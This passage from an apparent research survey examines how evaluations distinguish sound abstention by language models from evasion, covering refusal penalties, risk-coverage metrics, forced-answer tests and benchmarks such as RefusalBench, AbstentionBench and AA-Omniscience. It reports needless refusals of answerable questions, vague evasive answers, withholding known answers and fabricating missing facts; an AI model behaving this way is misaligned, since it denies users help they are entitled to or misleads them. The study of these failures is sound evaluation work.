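| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
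| No charge for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Charge of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Charge of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Charge of 1, no credit for the reason | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |

The penalty works much as the rewards predict. Suppose the model would get 60% of answerable questions right, and 80% of its explanations would pass. With no penalty, it should decline when the chance that a question is unanswerable exceeds 41%. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 65%. Most of the benefit came from raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5.

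In Liang and colleagues' experiments, including unanswerable questions in training lowered accuracy on answerable ones by about ten points, from 67.5% to 57.2%. They conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model, but the same training without unanswerable questions is a fairer baseline. Rewarding explanations raised the share of responses with the right reason by five points, less than one might expect. The imitation stage mattered far more, since without it that share was only 8.5%.

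Checking an explanation is harder than checking a refusal, because a reference lists the gap its writer had in mind and there may be others. In the blackboard problem, the editor deleted the starting number, but a model could also ask how many numbers there were, since either fact is enough to solve it. A verifier that compares this request with the reference might reject it. Liang and colleagues chose a strict verifier to make the reward harder to game, which probably makes such mistakes more common. They acknowledge that model judges may miss valid explanations.

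The check is still worth having, because a model can give a bare "I don't know" by luck or habit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, score the refusal and its reason separately. With their method, which monitors a model's reasoning and nudges it towards abstaining, Qwen3-14B declined 78% of unsolvable mathematics problems and gave a correct reason for 69%. They also interrupted models that were failing to abstain and asked why the problem had no answer. The models often explained the flaw correctly, even though they answered the problem when not interrupted. A reward for naming the gap might therefore build on an ability the models already have.

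With supplied passages, a checker can test an explanation for declining by confirming that the passages lack the item the response names and that the question needs it. A response may correctly say that the passages do not give the winner's age, for example, but that is no reason to decline a tax question. To test whether the item is needed, a developer could add it to the passages and see whether the question becomes answerable. Joren and colleagues' model judges whether passages are sufficient without seeing a reference answer, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. In this test, it would accept either request in the blackboard problem, though none of these studies tried it as a reward.

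## How can an evaluation tell sound abstention from evasion?

A checker can test the reason behind a single refusal. But comparing two models, or one model before and after training, requires summarizing hundreds of answers and abstentions, and a single score can make an evasive model look careful.

Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Model B gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 50. The table shows their total scores when a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0.

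| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Error costs 0.25 | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 55 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 43.75 | 40 | 30 |

A is better when the penalty for an error is less than 1 point, and B is better when it is more. They would tie on a leaderboard that deducted exactly 1 point per error. A score calculated with a single penalty therefore can't rank these models.

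Sometimes two systems rank the same way whatever the penalty for abstaining. Condessa and colleagues list three such cases, assuming that an abstention is never worse than an error or better than a correct answer. If two systems abstain equally often, or give equally many wrong answers, the one with more right answers is better. If they give equally many right answers, the one with fewer wrong answers is better. A and B differ in all three numbers, so none of these cases applies to them.

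### Matching coverage

An evaluator can make the two models abstain equally often if every answer comes with a confidence score. Withholding A's 30 least confident answers leaves it with 50, the same coverage as B. If 15 of those 30 were wrong, A is left with 45 right and 5 wrong, the same as B. The models are then equally good at this coverage and differ only in how readily they answer. If only 10 were wrong, A is left with 10 errors in 50 answers, compared with B's 5, so B is better at this coverage.

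Telling sound abstention from evasion requires confidence scores that separate one answer from another. *RefusalBench* asked models to state their confidence, and more than 73% of the responses gave the maximum value, although only 40% to 69% were correct. When most answers share one score, no cut-off can pick out the best half. Confidence estimated from several sampled answers, or from the model's activations, usually gives a finer ranking.

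The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the error rate over all coverage levels, so there is no need to choose one. Lower is better, but AURC depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right on 90% of questions and assigns confidence at random has an error rate of 10% at every coverage level, so its AURC is 0.10. A model that is right on half the questions and ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has an AURC of 0.15. The first model scores better, although its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain.

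AURC also gives great weight to the most confident answers, because they count at every coverage. If one answer in ten is wrong, the area is 0.29 when that answer is the most confident and 0.01 when it is the least confident. Confident errors deserve a heavier penalty, but a single faulty reference answer could raise the area just as much by causing a correct answer to be marked wrong. The average also includes coverages that nobody would use, such as 10% for a developer who needs answers to 80% of questions.

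A model that has learned when to abstain is even harder to place on a curve, because it gives only one point. Condessa and colleagues note that some such systems need retraining for each additional point. Evaluators can give each abstention a confidence of zero, but the area under the curve (AURC) may then barely change even when the model's behavior changes a lot. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compared several ways to make small RAG models abstain. One method cut the share of questions the models answered when given good passages from 79% to 33%, but the AURC moved only from 0.434 to 0.451.

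### Making the model answer

A forced-answer test reveals what B would have said to the 50 questions it declined, which matched coverage doesn't show. The evaluator asks the questions again and tells the model to answer every one.

If B gets 15 of the 50 right, its withheld answers had a 30% chance of being right, and withholding them was sensible on average for anyone who loses more than 0.43 points from an error. If it gets 35 right, it could have answered many of the questions correctly, and withholding was sensible on average only for someone who loses more than 2.3 points from an error.

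The same test can show whether training made a model more cautious or less able to answer. If a model's ordinary accuracy falls from 60% to 45% but its forced accuracy stays the same, it has become more cautious. If forced accuracy falls too, training has damaged its ability to answer. By this test, the binary factuality reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues made their model more cautious. In the collapse that Che and colleagues produced, the model was clearly evading, because it could still answer nearly all the questions it refused.

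Condessa and colleagues' "rejection quality" measures how well a system chooses which answers to withhold. It divides the ratio of wrong to right answers among withheld answers by the same ratio for all questions, so random abstention scores 1 on average. If B would have got 15 of its withheld answers right, the score is (35/15)/(40/60), or 3.5. If it would have got 35 right, the score is (15/35)/(20/80), or 1.7. The second score is still above 1, even though 70% of the withheld answers are right, because errors are more common among them than among B's answers overall. Rejection quality therefore doesn't show whether a model abstains too much.

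Setiawan's results allow a check similar to the forced-answer test. When the passages contained the answer, the models answered 92% of questions if the prompt didn't mention abstaining, and 79% if it told them to abstain when the passages were insufficient. Of the 378 answers that the second prompt removed, 45.8% had been correct.

A forced answer can be right by luck, especially in a multiple-choice test, so it helps to sample several. In a grounded task, the model can also answer from memory. A model that abstained because the passages lacked the answer did nothing wrong, even if it knew the answer, so the evaluator must also check whether the passages contain the answer.

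### Counting needless refusals

*RefusalBench* makes needless refusals easy to spot. Its single-passage version starts from 100 questions that every frontier model in the study had answered correctly. Language models then introduced a flaw into the question or passage, using 176 methods covering six kinds of problem: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions. Each flaw comes in three strengths, of which the two stronger call for a refusal and the weakest leaves the question answerable. Since the models could answer the original questions, refusing one with the weakest flaw is unlikely to reflect a lack of ability.

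In these tests, from October 2025, GPT-4o refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. It failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time when it should have, so a test with only unanswerable questions would have made it look extremely careful.

"Refusal accuracy" counts a refusal as correct only if the model also gives the right reason for it. A model that rightly refused but reported a contradiction when information was missing got no credit. The best scores were 73.0% with one passage (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 47.4% with several documents (DeepSeek-R1). GPT-4o often recognized that it should refuse but chose the right category only 54.1% of the time.

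Some of the test items have errors. Four language models wrote and checked them, and an item was kept only if all four approved it. An expert who reviewed 180 items from each version accepted 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the others. Some refusals counted as needless may therefore be justified, but faulty items can't plausibly explain a needless refusal rate above 60%.

### Catching vague and incomplete answers

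A model can also be evasive without refusing. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. If the model responds that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue, the source report fully supports the response, but the user still doesn't learn why revenue fell.

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three judge models decide whether the document supports every claim in a response. They also decide whether the response adequately addresses the request, and if it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate even if every claim is supported. This eligibility check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

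The effect may be small mainly because the check let many evasive answers pass. A response fails only if all three judges reject it, a rule Jacovi and colleagues chose so that only the worst responses would be removed. The individual judges were also weak. On 450 labeled responses, they agreed with the labels 67% to 70% of the time, and always choosing the more common label would have been right 67% of the time.

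A list of required facts gives the judge a more definite task. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists for questions about images. Human annotators write down the essential facts, and a judge decides separately whether a response covers them and whether it contradicts anything known. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage test on 67.7% of questions and the contradiction test on 58.8%. GPT-5 did worse on coverage (59.9%) and better on contradiction (64.7%). Overall accuracy, which requires passing both tests, was similar at 46.9% for Gemini and 44.1% for GPT-5, so it doesn't reflect the difference in how much each model tends to say.

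Without such a list, an evaluator can at least report the number of supported claims alongside their share of all claims. If training takes an answer from eight supported claims out of ten to four out of four, the share rises, but the drop in the count shows that half the useful content is gone. Padding can raise the count, so the evaluator still needs to check that the claims are relevant.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

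*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers many more reasons to abstain than missing passages. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog, and states the prescribed dose per kilogram but not her weight. Others rest on false premises, ask for opinions, or concern events after the model's training.

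In tests of 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training for step-by-step reasoning lowered abstention on these questions by an average of 24% in two comparisons, each between a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models were worse even on mathematics and science questions, where they often invented the missing information. They frequently expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers.

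Two pairs of models from early 2025 can't establish a general law. But the team also tracked another model, Tülu 3, through its training stages, and abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits the loss of refusals measured in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

Access to search can have a similar effect. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with the two halves matched in topic and length. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. For o4-mini, allowing more searches kept lowering abstention even after accuracy stopped improving.

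Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, but a model that always abstained would score 100%. They also measure precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, and find it generally high. However, precision depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones. Its precision is 80% if half the questions are unanswerable, but 31% if one in ten is, which may be closer to ordinary use. The share of answerable questions on which it abstains is 20% in both cases, so that rate is better to report than precision.

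### How often do recent models abstain?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asks models 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software, without search. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't state the penalty. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A second measure, the "hallucination rate", is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or got partly right.

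The last row of the table comes from *All evaluations*, an undated 2026 page by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures, assuming the formula hasn't changed.

| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
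| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in November 2025, when a model that declined every question would have come fourth. On the 2026 page, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, so a model that declined every question would no longer come close to the top.

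The improvement seems to come from knowledge rather than from readiness to abstain. Claude Fable 5.1 got almost twice as many questions right as Claude 4.1 Opus, but when it didn't know the answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one. The comparison is rough, because Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the test, and the questions a stronger model can't answer are probably harder for it to recognize as beyond its knowledge. The lowest hallucination rate on the 2026 page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests about a billion parameters. It must decline, or answer only partly, nearly every question it doesn't get right. That may be sensible for such a small model, but its rate could also be 1% if it were withholding answers it knew.

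In results from December 2025, Cheng and colleagues report how often models decline to answer with and without search. The wrong answers are the remainder, so they may include a few responses the grader couldn't classify.

| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Memory: declined | Search: right | Search: wrong | Search: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
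| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |

GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the questions when it had to answer from memory and less than a quarter when it could search, as one would hope. Claude 4.5 Opus declined slightly more often with search, even though it had answered more than half the questions wrong from memory. Its abstentions evidently didn't track its chance of being right across the two settings. These rates are specific to hard questions; the memory test, for instance, includes only questions that five other models had failed to answer.

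Cheng and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the attempted ones. It equals 2c/(n + m), where c is the number of right answers, n the number of questions and m the number attempted. As with F1@K, one more answer raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. That threshold is 0.39 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.12 for GPT-5 mini, so the F1 score rewards the weaker model for guesses that are much less likely to be right.

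Safety refusals also complicate the 2026 figures. When Claude Fable 5 declines a request on safety grounds, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, and counted the older model's answers in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. An evaluation of abstention should report safety refusals separately.

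### What counts as an abstention?

All of these rates depend on a judge, usually a model, deciding whether a response is an abstention. The rules for deciding this differ most on hedged and partial answers.

In an example from Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the response counts as "not attempted" and earns 0 because the model said it didn't know. Mohammadi would treat the two names as a claim, and the u65 formula for candidate sets would award 0.65. Under Jackson and colleagues' rule, at least, a model gains nothing by attaching a guess to a disclaimer, even if the guess is right.

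They draw finer distinctions among imprecise answers. Giving 25 when the exact figure is 24.8 counts as partly correct and earns 0, the same as an abstention, but giving a software version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" counts as wrong and loses a point.

Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention much more broadly, to include answers with sufficient caveats, answers that cover several readings of an ambiguous question, and partial answers. An admissions assistant that answers two parts of a student's question and says it can't answer the third would therefore count as abstaining, just as if it had said "I don't know" to all three. Both responses succeed if the question is labeled unanswerable and count as needless abstentions if it is labeled answerable, so the benchmark can't distinguish the more useful response from the less useful one.

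Judges also make mistakes when applying a rule. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If its errors are equally likely in both directions, a model that abstains on 10% of questions appears to abstain on about 20%, and one that abstains on 90% appears to abstain on about 80%. Measured differences in abstention rate between models therefore shrink by about a quarter. The judge's prompt also included the label saying whether the model should abstain, and warned that the label might be unreliable. If the judge relied on this label anyway, it would make models look better than they are.

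Judge models need to be checked against human annotations, even when they agree with each other, because they can make the same mistakes. Xie and colleagues found that three judge models agreed with each other on 92.3% of decisions about abstention, but the judge's decisions matched human annotations only 84% of the time. Judge errors are a particular danger when comparing a model before and after training, because training may change how the model phrases its doubts and so how often the judge misclassifies them.

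One solution is to take the decision away from the judge. Setiawan had models fill in a form with a field that allowed only "answer" or "abstain", and *RefusalBench* uses refusal codes. A program can read both without error. But a form with two options can't record a partial answer, and a model that selects "abstain" on a form may behave differently when it writes freely.

### When the passages are misleading

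A reliable record of abstentions is still not enough if the label for when to abstain is debatable. In August 2026, Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions with good, partly irrelevant, missing and misleading evidence. He created the misleading evidence by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, such as another singer's name, and adding four passages that didn't contain the answer.

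When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence but an average of 41.6% of those with misleading evidence. The latter rate ranged from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets. Of the answers given with misleading evidence, 63% contained the false name or fact and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first reduced the average only to 37.8%.

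Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure to abstain. That seems harsh, because the passage appears to contain the answer. A faithfulness checker would accept an answer that repeated the false name, and so might a careful person with no other source. The models could rarely rely on memory instead, since without passages they answered only 12% of these questions correctly. The test measures resistance to false documents, which is a different skill from noticing that evidence is missing, and a combined score would hide the difference.

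A low answer rate on misleading passages can also reflect evasion. Setiawan also tried withholding any answer that conflicted with what the model confidently said from memory. This cut the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3%, but it also withheld half of the answers that the models had got right from good passages. Much of the apparent skepticism was evasion, which only the paired design reveals, because it also tests the same questions with good passages.
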